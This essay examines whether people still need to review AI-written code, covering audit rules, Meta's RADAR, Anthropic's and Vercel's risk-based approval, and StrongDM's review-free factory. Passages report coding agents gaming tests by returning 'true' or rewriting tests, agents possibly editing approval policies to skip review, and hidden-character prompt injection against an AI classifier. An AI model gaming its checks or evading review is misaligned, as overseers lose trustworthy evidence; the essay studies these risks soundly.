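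Amazon denies much of this. It told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers don't need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). In a public rebuttal, it said reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. It accepted that in one of the incidents an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, but said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code.

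Several outlets reported a separate 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 retail systems that directly affect customers, such as ordering and payments. Engineers changing those systems needed additional approvals, more documentation and automatic reliability checks. NDTV, citing documents seen by Business Insider, quotes Treadwell as describing "controlled friction" in the most important parts of the retail business.

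Amazon could have tightened approval for its critical systems without making a special rule for AI, in which case its denial would be true. But that wouldn't explain the briefing note, which the Financial Times reported was specifically about AI-assisted changes. Amazon may have dropped the sign-off rule, never put it into force, or meant something narrower by it. In any case, the reported measures fall short of requiring a person to approve every change. The sign-off rule would have covered only less senior engineers using AI, and the reset covered only critical systems for three months. Amazon seems instead to add human approval where a mistake would be expensive.

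The wiki incident happened with a person in the loop, who read the AI's advice and acted on it. A rule requiring human review of AI-written code wouldn't have applied, because the AI hadn't written any.

### What auditors and regulators require

Companies often keep human approval because they believe they have to. The requirement usually comes from an audit. For a SOC 2 report, for example, an outside auditor examines a company's controls over security and similar matters. The law doesn't require one, but business customers often ask for it before they buy.

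SOC 2 criterion CC8.1 calls for a company to authorize, document, test and approve changes to its software, among other steps, but it doesn't mention a person reading code. Mirage's *10x Faster Change Management. Compliance Included*, a software company's account of its own audit, interprets the criterion as human review in practice, "or at least controls that prove no single person can unilaterally ship risky changes." If a company's written policy is that an engineer approves every change, the auditor will look for those approvals.

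The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also requires management at US public companies to assess internal controls over financial reporting, and at larger companies an outside auditor examines those controls too. Software is relevant because a faulty or dishonest change to a billing system can alter reported revenue. The usual safeguard is separation of duties, which prevents one person from writing a change, approving it and putting it into use. Earthly, a company that sells compliance tools, lists separation of duties among the controls that support both Sarbanes-Oxley and SOC 2 audits, but the Act itself has no rule about reviewing code.

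Separation of duties is hard to apply to agents. If a developer sets an agent a task and then approves the result, the author and the approver are formally different, but one person has controlled everything. GitHub and Stripe avoid this by sending the change to someone else. An AI reviewer could also provide some separation if the developer can't change its instructions or switch it off.

The best-known legal requirement for human oversight is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people need to be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 14 requires people to approve each output for only one use, the remote identification of people by their faces or other biometric features, where at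 least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Ordinary coding agents don't fall under Article 14. The Act classes a system as high-risk because of its use, for example in hiring, credit scoring, border control or the safety of medical devices, and writing business software isn't on the list. A system that assigned work to developers according to their behavior, or graded their performance, could count as high-risk because it affects employment. If a coding agent helps to build a hiring system, the hiring system has to meet the Act's requirements, but the agent itself doesn't become high-risk. None of these duties apply yet, because an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

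### An audit without human approval of every change

Mirage has tested how much flexibility the audit rules allow. Within a year it increased the number of changes per employee by 146%, and changes began to pile up because its policy required an engineer to approve each one. After discussions with its auditors, Richey May, it adopted a different policy. Someone posted the company's account on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, under the headline "We don't require human review on most PRs anymore."

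A program now sorts each change by the files it touches. If any of them is on a high-risk list, a person other than the author must approve the whole change. The list includes login and identity systems, customer encryption, database changes, outside software that the product depends on, and the release process. Any other change can merge once an AI reviewer, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus, has approved it. The system blocks the change if the reviewer gives anything but a clear approval. The sorting rules are also on the high-risk list, so a developer can't reclassify a risky file without another person's approval.

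The headline omits the last part of Mirage's policy, a weekly review in which a person checks every change that merged on the AI's approval. Mirage uses the findings to improve the automatic checks. So people still look at all the code, but they may not see low-risk changes until up to a week after they merge.

At least one audit firm has accepted that a person need not approve every change before it is merged. That is a serious objection to the claim that audits require such approval, but the example covers only one firm and one client, and other companies seem unsure. In *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, a user of a compliance company's forum asks whether anyone already treats an AI's pass or fail as the approval that an auditor checks.

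The policy is a weaker answer to the argument about plausible errors. The team can learn how its system works from a weekly review, but the review can't stop a bad change from reaching customers in the meantime. If the flawed billing repair merged on a Monday, the business could lose several days of renewals from customers with two subscriptions before anyone read the code. The shortened list that Mirage published has no entry for billing, so a business that copied it would need to add one.

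### Reading the code or owning the result

The last argument, and probably the most common, is about responsibility. Osmani quotes an old IBM training saying: "A computer can never be held accountable." An employer can retrain or dismiss an engineer, but an agent has no job or reputation to lose. The Rust project tells contributors that they are responsible for their contributions and can't blame a language model. Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that a person should be answerable, but they disagree about whether that person has to have read the code.

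Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argued in an interview that people who approve agents' actions over and over soon do it badly (quoted in Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*). He was talking mainly about approval prompts, but critics of code review also say that reviewers rubber-stamp changes. He proposes "accountability end to end." Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, and the logs record which person it acted for. If Brandwine's agent writes and runs a script that causes an outage, he is responsible, whether or not he approved the script. Hembree points out that Amazon sells AI agents to businesses and would profit if customers stopped requiring agents to wait for human approval.

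Brandwine's position has precedents in other work. Managers routinely answer for work they haven't read, and a restaurant owner is responsible for meals that someone else cooked. Making a person responsible for the result also gives them a reason to choose good tests and limit what the agent can access. Approval alone doesn't create that incentive if everyone knows the reviewer had only two minutes to review the change.

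But holding developers responsible for results gives weak protection against harm that is slow to appear or hard to trace. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) includes a memo in which Amazon's senior engineers recommend judging colleagues by long-term outcomes. The engineers acknowledge that these outcomes can arrive late, are difficult to measure and are hard to separate from other trends. If the billing repair loses a few renewals each week, the company may blame the economy or a price rise and never connect the loss to the developer.

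Naming a responsible person can also be a way to shift blame. The Next Web reports in *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* that IBM has warned that putting humans in the loop can amount to "liability laundering", and has called instead for human accountability at every stage of AI development. A reviewer who has to approve 50 changes a day can't prevent many faults, but the company can point to the reviewer's approval when something breaks. The same could happen under Brandwine's system if a company made engineers answer for agents whose permissions and deadlines they didn't control.

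Responsibility therefore seems to require the power to stop or limit the work, and enough evidence to judge it before it can do harm. Reading the code is one source of evidence, and often not the best. Osmani asks authors to state what a change is for, prove that it works, give its level of risk and tell the reviewer where to look. He thinks an author who can't do this doesn't understand the change well enough to ask for approval. A developer who has watched the billing repair handle a timeout in the payment company's test mode has better grounds to take responsibility for it than a colleague who skimmed the code and clicked "approve". But the developer would still have to think of the customer with two subscriptions, and might do so only on reading the line that compares the amounts.

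## The case for sending only risky changes to a person

Supporters of risk-based review argue that reviewers have limited attention and that a team should use it where a mistake would do the most harm. They would have someone read the billing repair, where a colleague who read the line that compares the amounts might have saved some customers' renewals. Most changes contain no such line, and supporters would let an agent approve a new button color or the deletion of unused code.

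### When reading a change is worth the time

The argument rests on a comparison of costs. Having someone read a change before it merges pays off when

*p* × *c* × *H* > *R*

where *p* is the chance that the change contains a harmful fault, *c* is the chance that the reviewer would catch it, *H* is the cost of the harm, and *R* is the cost of the reviewer's time. Suppose a review costs $60 and reviewers catch half of all harmful faults. If a billing repair has a 2% chance of a fault that would cost $50,000, reading it saves $500 on average. If a new button color has a 0.1% chance of a fault that would cost $1,000, reading it saves 50 cents. These figures are invented, and they leave out whatever the team learns by reading. But they show why a rule that treats both changes alike wastes time on one of them.

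Companies that use risk-based review mostly estimate *p* with a model and handle *H* by listing the code that a person must always review. They tend to say less about *c*, although reviewing even a very risky change doesn't help if the review wouldn't catch the fault.

Vercel, a company that hosts websites, studied code reviews in the codebase behind its own site, where every change needed a person's approval. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* reports that people approved more than half of the changes without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes, while the average change waited 29 hours to merge. Vercel concluded that mandatory review there was "already theater". These figures don't prove that the reviews were useless, because a reviewer can read good code carefully and have no comments.

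### How Meta's RADAR sorts changes

In May 2026, Meta described a much larger system in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports that over one year, the significant lines of code in each change that a person merged rose by 105.9%. Changes per developer per month rose by 51%, and Meta attributes more than 80% of that increase to agents. If the two figures can be combined, each developer was producing about three times as much code for others to read. Reviewers got to a shrinking share of changes within 24 hours, and some large groups had thousands waiting for review.

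Meta's answer is RADAR, short for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review. A change must pass every stage that applies to it, or it goes to a person.

1. **Source.** RADAR first separates changes by people from changes by automated sources. Some automated sources are programs that apply a fixed edit everywhere, such as replacing an old function name. Engineers approve such a program once, and its changes then skip the AI review. An AI agent may write a different edit each time, so each of its changes goes through the later stages.
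2. **Eligibility.** Meta's agent RACER works from runbooks, which are standing prompts for one kind of job. A runbook qualifies only if it has caused no production incidents in 60 days, has merged enough changes to judge, and has a low rate of reverts and rejections. It also has a daily limit, which ranges from 10 to 2,000 changes. A human author needs a suitable job or more than ten changes in the past year, and must belong to a team that takes turns being on call.
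3. **Static checks.** Fixed rules exclude open-source code, code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and anything that already requires an extra review. For human authors, RADAR also looks for forbidden phrases and certain kinds of files.
4. **Risk score.** A model called the Diff Risk Score estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident.
5. **AI review.** An AI reviewer reads the code and sorts each edit into safe and risky categories. Safe ones include formatting, added tests and the removal of unused code. The reviewer must report confidence of at least 8 out of 10, and a single sign of risk, such as a logic error or a security hole, rules out automatic approval.
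6. **Final validation.** Deterministic checks, which give the same answer every time, run before the merge. An automated change then waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject it.

The Diff Risk Score is itself a language model. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues explain that Meta further trained one of its Llama models on the company's own code changes. Meta then trained it to predict the label, 1 or 0, at the end of each past change. The score for a new change comes from the probability the model assigns to each label.

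RADAR uses the score as a percentile, so a threshold of P20 admits the 20% of changes with the lowest scores.

| Source of the change | Usual threshold | Changes that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Human author | P5 | The safest 5% |
| Automated source, by default | P20 | The safest 20% |
| Runbook with a strong record | P50 | The safest 50% |

People face the strictest threshold because their changes are harder to predict. A runbook does one narrow job repeatedly, so its record is a good guide to its next change, while a developer could be working on anything. Each organization within Meta can also set its own thresholds, and one has effectively dropped the risk score for automated changes and relies on the AI reviewer.

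Changes by human authors can receive two levels of approval. A change that passes the stages above can merge at once, and a person reviews it afterwards. If it also meets stricter criteria, nobody has to review it. The author can always choose to wait for a human reviewer.

### Two changes on their way through RADAR

Adams and colleagues don't trace an individual change, but their rules are detailed enough to follow two invented ones.

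In the first, a runbook that removes unused code finds a function that nothing calls any more, which once formatted invitations for a feature Meta has dropped. RACER deletes it, checks that everything still builds, and submits the change. The runbook has a clean 60-day record and hasn't reached its daily limit, and the file isn't in an excluded area. The risk score puts the change at the 30th percentile, above the default limit of P20 but within the P50 limit for a trusted runbook. The AI reviewer classifies the deletion as removal of unused code, with a confidence of 9. The last checks pass, nobody objects during the delay, and the change merges without anyone reading it.

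The second is the double-charge repair. A developer had an agent write it but submits it under her own name, so RADAR would probably treat it as a human author's change, though Adams and colleagues acknowledge that AI assistance blurs the line between human and AI authorship. If Meta's rules list the billing file as falling under Sarbanes-Oxley, the change goes to a person at the third stage, whatever its risk score.

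If the file were missing from the list, the repair could merge without prior review only if it scored among the safest 5% of changes and the AI reviewer found no business logic that needed human judgment. It would probably fail at least one of those tests, but both are estimates. The rule about listed files works every time, if someone has remembered to list the file.

### What RADAR's safety figures mean

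By the time of the study, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes, merged 331,720 of them, and reached 25,000 reviews a day. Its changes had one third the revert rate and one fiftieth the production incident rate of other changes at Meta.

RADAR picks changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble, so these ratios don't show that AI review is safer than human review. The risk score alone could account for much of the gap. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then cause incidents at 13.5 times the rate of the rest, even without AI review. RADAR's eligibility rules and excluded areas narrow the pool further. A fair test would take changes that RADAR classifies as safe and send a random half of them to people.

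Meta's way of counting also makes RADAR look slightly better than it is. The revert and incident rates are shares of all the changes RADAR reviewed, including about 200,000 that it didn't merge. Some of those may never have been merged, so they couldn't have broken anything. In the worst case, if every revert and incident came from changes RADAR merged, the revert rate for those changes would be just over half that of other changes, and the incident rate would be about one thirty-first of theirs.

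The case for risk-based review still holds if the AI is not the better reviewer, as long as the changes that no person reads do little harm. The ratios suggest that RADAR is good at finding such changes. But Adams and colleagues give no absolute rates, so an outsider can't tell whether the merged changes led to three incidents or 300.

A footnote gives some evidence about *c*, the chance that a reviewer would have caught the fault. Experts at Meta examined the incidents by hand and seem to have decided, though the wording is rather unclear, that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. If so, reviewing those changes would have taken time without preventing any incidents. However, the experts already knew what had gone wrong and were judging their own company's system.

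Meta also reports that RADAR cut the median time from publishing a change to closing it by "over 330%" compared with changes that people reviewed. Adams and colleagues don't define this figure, and a time can't fall by more than 100%. They may mean that the changes people reviewed took 330% longer, or 4.3 times as long, which would make the fall about 77%. If they mean 3.3 times as long, the fall would be about 70%. They also report a 35% fall in the median time that changes spent waiting for and undergoing review.

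They are more cautious about the loss of shared knowledge. They think it is acceptable for now because RADAR handles different kinds of changes from those people typically review, but that it might not stay acceptable as RADAR covers more of the code.

### Zero, one or two people at Anthropic

RADAR began with routine changes at a company where people still review much of the code. The Claude Code team has gone further, since Claude writes about 90% of the product's code. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a goal of merging most changes with at most one person involved, without increasing reverts or incidents. That person can be the author, so a change may merge without a colleague looking at it.

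Review starts before a change is submitted. Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reads the code without the history of the session that produced it. Once the change is open, several agents look for bugs in parallel, others vote on each finding, and the author sees only the findings that survive the vote. A separate review looks for security problems. Failed tests or unresolved findings from either review block the merge.

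A classifier then decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change. An agent's approval never counts as a person's. Changes to certain files always need a person's approval. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's commentary on the team's process, lists billing, the program that updates Claude Code on users' machines, and the files that control the automatic checks. A mistake in the last two, as in Mirage's protected sorting rules, can disable the means of catching or repairing other mistakes.

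After approval, the checks run again on the latest version of the codebase, in case another merge has caused a conflict. New code usually sits behind a flag, a switch that turns a feature off without a new release. Anthropic's employees get the feature first, then users on the newest version, then those on the stable one. If something breaks, the team turns off the flag, reverts the change or fixes it. This probably protects well against faults in an app's menus, but it can't undo a double charge.

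The team also had to limit the number of review rounds, because one change went through more than 50 overnight. The AI reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the approach. The team turns each past incident into a test case for the reviewer, and drops any change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model that doesn't improve its score on these tests.

From June to September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled and the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. The team could still have reverted more changes in total. For example, if it merged 1,000 changes in June and reverted 50, then with twice the merges and a share 40% lower, it would revert 60 of 2,000 in September.

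The process isn't the only possible reason for the fall in the revert rate. Wang also mentions earlier review, more automated checking and faster ways to undo mistakes, but doesn't date them, so their effects can't be separated from that of asking fewer people to approve. Anthropic's models were improving too, and paddo was already writing about Claude Opus 5.5 in late September. Agents may also have split their work into smaller, safer changes. A team that can switch off a faulty feature with a flag has less reason to revert the change behind it, so some faults may no longer appear in the revert rate. Incidents would be a better measure, but Wang gives no figures for them.

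One standing objection to this arrangement is that every reviewer is the same model that wrote the code. In paddo's own logs, models from other companies seem to find serious bugs that Claude lets through. The other objection is that a change that needs no approvals may leave a part of the codebase that nobody knows. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) highlights the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete picture of the codebase in their head. Few engineers ever did for a large product, but someone usually knew each part.

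### Risk-based approval as a product

Anthropic now sells a version of this process. *Introducing Claude Ship* (Anthropic, 2026), published in November, presents three agents. One reviews changes, and another repairs failed checks and answers comments. The third, Claude Approvals, applies a policy that the team keeps in a file alongside its code. The team can describe in ordinary language which routine changes Claude may approve and which changes need a person. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Claude Ship* that GitHub had let its own agent, Copilot, approve changes since September.

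According to *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026), Anthropic recommends that most customers start in observe-only mode, in which the agent's decisions don't affect merging. The article's example from Anthropic's own use is a very low-risk change. A customer had misread the documentation for a data service, so an agent wrote a correction, a documentation reviewer approved it, and it merged the same evening.

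Anyone who wants fewer reviews could edit the policy file to get them, and so could an agent trying to finish a task. In *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, Osmani (2026) explains that the command that starts the process won't commit edits to files that set rules, so the developer has to commit them by hand. Osmani works at Anthropic and co-wrote the Claude Code team's account, so his support for the method isn't independent evidence that it works.

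### Vercel's rollout in three phases

Vercel tested its classifier before relying on it and published more figures than Anthropic did. The classifier is a language model that reads the code, title and description of each change and labels it high or low risk. Changes to logins, payments, security, infrastructure or data integrity count as high risk. The model must quote lines from the change before it gives the label, which is meant to keep it from judging by the title. Regardless of the model's label, a change to 100 or more files is always treated as high risk, and changes to certain protected files always need a person's review.

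In the first phase, the classifier only labeled each change, while Vercel spent about three weeks improving the instructions. In the second, engineers saw the label and the reasons for it, and could click "Incorrect?" to dispute them. An agent began approving low-risk changes only in the third phase. Vercel had decided beforehand to stop if the revert rate rose above 5.1% (three times the usual rate), if rollbacks of live versions tripled, or if engineers turned against the system.

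By April 2026, 58% of changes merged without a human reviewer. Average time to merge fell 62%, from 29 hours to 10.9. The team reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review, and two (0.39%) of the 513 low-risk changes that people reviewed anyway.

This is a better comparison than Meta's because both groups were low risk. It also shows how much the sorting matters, since even the low-risk changes that people reviewed had less than a quarter of the 1.7% revert rate that Vercel started from. But authors chose whether to ask for a review, and they probably asked more often when they were unsure. At a rate of 0.39%, Vercel would also have expected only two or three reverts among the 671, so zero could easily be luck. The result is good evidence against a large rise in faults but weak evidence against a small one.

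If the argument about attention is right, people should also review risky changes better once they have fewer changes to read. Reviewers went from reviewing 13 changes a week to just over five, and the wait for a first review of large, high-risk changes fell from 24.7 hours to 9. The share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%, but Vercel took the last figure from the second stage of the project. If that means the phase with visible labels, a person still had to review every change, and the labels may have prompted the concerns. Reviewers rubber-stamped high-risk changes about as often as before (11.9% against 12.4%). So people reached the risky changes sooner, but it's less clear that they read them more carefully.

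One incident during the experiment began with a change to how the site redirects visitors. The classifier had correctly labeled the change high risk, and a person reviewed and approved it.

### Other companies' results

Intercom, which makes customer service software, also lets AI approve changes. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* defends this partly by arguing that speed makes software safer. The company releases code hundreds of times a day, and a merged change goes live in 12 minutes on average. Each release is therefore small, the author still remembers the work when a fault appears, and a repair can reach customers as quickly as the fault did. This argument holds for faults that someone notices quickly, but if a change gradually reduces renewals, releasing it faster only makes the loss start sooner.

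Bates reports in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that AI had approved 500 changes at Customer.io, a marketing software company, with no production incidents. Time to merge had fallen from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes. Zero incidents in 500 changes is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. At that rate, a business that merges 400 such changes a week would have about two incidents a week.

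Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* describes a similar system, in which a narrow set of changes needs only an AI reviewer. Rewind thinks other changes deserve more than one reviewer, for example a change to the code that keeps each customer's data separate. Risk-based review calls for extra reviews where the danger is greatest, though most accounts of it concentrate on the reviews a company can skip.

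### What an extra reviewer adds

Meta tested that half of the argument in an experiment. Over five weeks, Paraspatki and colleagues took the 5% of changes with the highest risk scores, 15,794 changes, and split them at random into two groups. One group went through ordinary review. In the other, a program assigned an additional reviewer who knew the code or had worked with the author, and a warning appeared if the author tried to merge without approval from that reviewer or another expert. Authors could dismiss the warning by giving a reason, or clear the high-risk signal by adding a way to switch the new code off.

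With the extra reviewer, authors abandoned 13% more changes, and reviewers wrote 6% more comments. The number of changes whose final version scored below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%, while the time from publication to merge rose by only 0.45%. These percentages are relative increases, not shares of all changes.

Because changes got the extra reviewer at random, the new procedure almost certainly caused these differences, which makes the experiment stronger evidence than any of the before-and-after figures. Its measures are less satisfactory. The researchers tracked comments, abandoned changes and risk scores, and reported no effect on reverts or incidents. A lower risk score is a doubtful sign of success when authors know that it gets them past the warning. Scores may have fallen because authors removed the danger, because they only rewrote the parts that the model associates with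 danger, or both, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Assigning an expert raised the time people spent looking at each change by only 0.97%, though the expert may have read more usefully than someone else would have. Engineers complained that the program often picked the wrong person. In a second, two-week experiment on 5,372 changes, Meta compared the old way of choosing reviewers with a new one that gave more weight to recent, substantial work with the author and the code. Under the new method, reviewers spent 10.8% more time on the changes and the person chosen commented 9.9% more often. The new method had no detectable further effect on the final risk scores. If a company wants more attention on its risky changes, choosing the right reviewer seems to matter at least as much as the number of people it asks.

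### When a risky change looks safe

The main danger of risk-based review is that a harmful change gets labeled low-risk and is merged without anyone reading it. If people reviewed every change, even a careless reviewer might have noticed it by luck.

Such errors are fairly common. Vercel tuned its classifier to err toward sending changes to people, but the classifier still labeled 7% of changes to data integrity and 8% of security changes as low risk. The list of protected files would stop some of those security changes. In Meta's example setting, the score misses 40% of the changes that cause incidents. RADAR is much stricter than that with human authors, excluding 95% of their changes, but it excludes half of the changes from its most trusted runbooks.

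Size is a poor guide to risk. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a one-line change to a live service that looked routine and was of a kind that people usually approve quickly. It would have broken the service's login checks, but an AI reviewer caught it. A classifier that judged risk by size would not have sent the change to a person, though a person would probably have approved it anyway.

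Lists of dangerous files don't solve the problem either, because a change to an unlisted file can cause damage elsewhere. Suppose an agent tidies a shared function that rounds numbers for display. The file isn't on the list, the edit is three lines long, and the function's tests pass. But the billing system also uses the function to calculate sales tax, and it now charges some customers a cent too much. To detect this risk, a classifier would have to check everything that depends on the changed code. Vercel's classifier works from the change, its title and its description, and labels the change low risk if it finds no evidence of risk there.

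The tests and the AI reviewer also check such a change, so several safeguards have to fail before it merges. But the AI reviewer and the classifier add little protection if they share the agent's assumption that only the display uses the function.

People can also exploit a classifier. An outsider could use invisible characters to hide instructions to the model in a change. Vercel strips out such characters, never lets its agent approve changes from unknown contributors, and lets the model return only a label and its reasons. It admits that no single defense is absolute. Honest developers may be a more ordinary problem, because once they learn what gets a low-risk label, they can split one risky change into several that each look harmless.

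Thresholds can also drift. Meta relaxed one of RADAR's thresholds from P25 to P50 after good results, and reports no loss of safety since. That may have been the right decision, but other things at Meta changed during the same period, and incidents are rare enough that a modest rise could take a long time to show. P50 also means only the safer half of changes, however safe that half is. If agents' changes become riskier overall and Meta recalculates the percentiles, P50 will let through changes that it would once have stopped.

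Errors that cause neither a revert nor an incident are the hardest to find. Vercel's engineers can report a wrong label only if someone looks at the change, and people don't choose which changes to review at random. A company could have people read a random sample of the changes it calls safe, without telling them which ones had skipped review. If Vercel sampled one change in 50, its engineers would read about five a week, far fewer than if they reviewed every such change weekly, as Mirage does.

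## The case for ending human code review

Monperrus, a software engineering researcher in Stockholm, thinks a person's careful reading is no longer the best check for most changes. Risk-based review treats such reading as the best check available and saves it for the changes that need it most. His June 2026 paper reports no new experiment, so each step of his argument depends on what others have measured in earlier studies.

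### Monperrus's argument

Monperrus argues that agents can serve each purpose of code review more cheaply than people can. To find defects, an agent can trace how data moves through a program and read the whole file, its tests and its history, while a person reads the changed lines. An agent can also enforce naming and documentation conventions, check systematically for known kinds of security hole, and write an explanation of each change as it merges. He lists team awareness as a purpose but does not argue separately that agents can serve it. He concedes that teams may lose the informal conversations that pass on unwritten knowledge, and suggests replacing them with pair programming and mentoring.

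Much of his evidence is about writing code. SWE-bench tests whether an agent can fix a bug that someone has described, which is a different task from finding one. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) later tested review more directly in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* They gave AI reviewers 1,000 changes from open-source projects, each containing a bug that people had found before or after the merge. The best model identified the bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time, compared with 47.7% for a model about five months older. Results were up to 25.5% worse on a large company's private code, where bugs more often depended on knowledge of the project. Agents are improving quickly at review, but scores on public code may overstate how well they would do at a business with its own rules.

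Monperrus next argues that having agents write code and people review it is a dead end. An agent can produce hundreds of lines of plausible, consistent code whose faults appear only when someone runs the tests or traces the data. Reviewers can't easily do either while reading code on a screen, so they approve the change because it looks right and the tests pass. That approval gives the company a record but little protection. He also thinks the arrangement can't scale, because reviewers don't keep pace with agents.

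Meta's backlog supports the point about scale. The point about assurance is weaker, because the evidence for it shows that people review badly when hurried, not that they can't review agents' code well. A team could also merge fewer changes, as the Rust project does when AI-written changes pile up.

Finally, Monperrus claims that routine human inspection is no longer worth the time it takes. In the earlier formula, the benefit of a human review should include only the faults that AI reviewers would miss. Monperrus thinks there are fewer and fewer of these, while human review takes as much time as ever. He puts that time at 10–15% of working hours and cites the Google study, but the study reported a median of 2.6 hours a week, about 6.5% of a 40-hour week. He doesn't estimate the benefit, so he can't show that the time spent now outweighs it.

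Whether human review is worth its cost probably depends on the change. If the risks in the earlier billing and button examples were those left after AI review, a human review of the billing repair would pay for itself by catching just 6% of harmful faults, while even a perfect review of the button color change would save only $1.

### How far this is from risk-based review

Monperrus accepts much of that distinction, since he keeps human approval for high-risk, novel and regulated changes. He also wants uncertain agents to pass their changes to a person. His proposal is risk-based review with a much larger category of safe changes. He counts small features, bug fixes, updates to outside software and reorganized code as routine, whereas RADAR normally lets through only the safest 5% of human authors' changes.

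He doesn't say what should happen when his categories conflict. The double-charge repair is a bug fix, which he would call routine, but it is also a change to payments. A team that adopted his proposal would still need a list of protected files or a classifier, and a classifier would make errors like those Vercel found in its own.

In *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review*, Crosley draws on experience running a similar system, in which three AI reviewers check each change. Crosley agrees that people should stop inspecting code line by line, but thinks Monperrus is wrong to treat human judgment as an occasional exception. Crosley argues that on every change that matters, someone has to decide what "correct" means before an agent can check for it, so the person's work moves from the end of the task to the beginning.

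### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM, which sells software that controls who can use a company's systems, has put nearly all the human work at the beginning. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a three-person team there that forbids people to write or review code. McCarthy, a co-founder of StrongDM, makes no exception for risky changes, even though a fault in its software could let an intruder in. People write specifications and test scenarios, and agents write code, run it and revise it until the results are good enough. StrongDM reserves human effort for stating what the software is for and for "systems-level correction", which presumably means repairing the process that produced bad code instead of the code itself.

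The team began with ordinary tests, and its agents took shortcuts. One was to write `return true`, which makes a function return "yes" every time. If the function controls who may open a file, and the tests try only people who are allowed to, it passes every test but lets anyone open the file. An agent can also rewrite a test in the codebase so that faulty code passes.

StrongDM therefore uses scenarios that describe what a user does from start to finish, and often stores them where the agents writing the code can't see them. McCarthy compares them to a holdout set, the data that machine learning researchers keep out of training to check whether a model has learned a pattern or memorized answers. For the billing bug, a scenario might follow one customer through a timeout and check that their bank statement shows a single charge. Hiding the scenario prevents the agent from writing code that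 works only for that customer.

An AI model judges the results, and the team measures "satisfaction", the share of all runs that would probably satisfy the user. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team had agents build working imitations of services such as Slack, Google Docs and Okta, which handles logins. The imitations let the team test failures that would be dangerous to cause in a live service. But the team also has to trust that the imitations are accurate, because software that works with an imitation of Okta may fail with the real one.

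Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, compares the hidden scenarios to hiring an outside team of testers, which is expensive but works well. He visited the team three months after it formed and saw working demonstrations. He is less impressed by McCarthy's advice to spend at least $1,000 a day per engineer on tokens, which he calculates as $20,000 a month. McCarthy publishes no figures on faults or incidents, so outsiders know that three people can build software this way but not how reliable it is.

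### Shapiro's levels

*The Five Levels* (2026), by Dan Shapiro, borrows its scheme from the levels of driving automation that a US road safety agency created in 2013. There are six levels because the count starts at zero. The table follows Willison's (2026) summary in *The Five Levels*.

| Level | Shapiro's name | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spicy autocomplete | Writes the code, with suggestions from AI |
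| 1 | Coding intern | Hands over minor pieces and reviews them fully |
| 2 | Junior developer | Works alongside the model and reviews every line |
| 3 | Developer | Reviews code full-time while AI writes most of it |
| 4 | Engineering team | Works on specifications and plans, like a manager |
| 5 | Dark software factory | Designs the system that turns specifications into software |

StrongDM is at level 5, which is named after factories where robots work with the lights off because they don't need to see. The arrangement Monperrus calls a dead end is level 3, and his own proposal falls somewhere between levels 4 and 5. Shapiro knew only a handful of teams at level 5, each with fewer than five people.

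### Control without reading code

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes someone who, unlike StrongDM's engineers, couldn't realistically read the code. She had no formal training in software engineering, but directed agents to build a platform that a healthcare practice uses for notes, scheduling and payroll. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice and checked her account against six months of project records where they could.

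She approved the approach to each feature before an agent built it. A separate agent, which hadn't seen the first one's conversation, reviewed the code, and no person read it. She then tried the feature in a private copy of the system and decided whether to release it, so a person still approved every change. She also decided which lessons went into the rulebook that the main agent reread at the start of every session. The coding agents had no access to the live system's data.

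Trying a page or a workflow told her whether it behaved as she intended. The trouble came with things she couldn't see, where she had to rely on automatic checks:

- Several backup monitors confirmed that steps in the process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed.
- An audit stopped running without reporting a failure.
- A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result, so missing checks disappeared from the total.
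- A monitor mistook slow but legitimate work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations.

She learned to test her checks by deliberately recreating a failure and confirming that the check caught it. Ferris and Bonilla compared her checks with four outside lists of security concerns and rules, and found that the checks addressed 69 of the 84 items. That shows wide coverage, but a check can address the right subject and still not work, as happened with the backup monitors. The study covers one person who helped design the process it describes, and it can't show whether the process reduced faults. It does suggest which faults to worry about. Someone who only tries the payment page could easily miss a double charge, because the page may look normal while the bank records two payments.

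### When writer and reviewer share a blind spot

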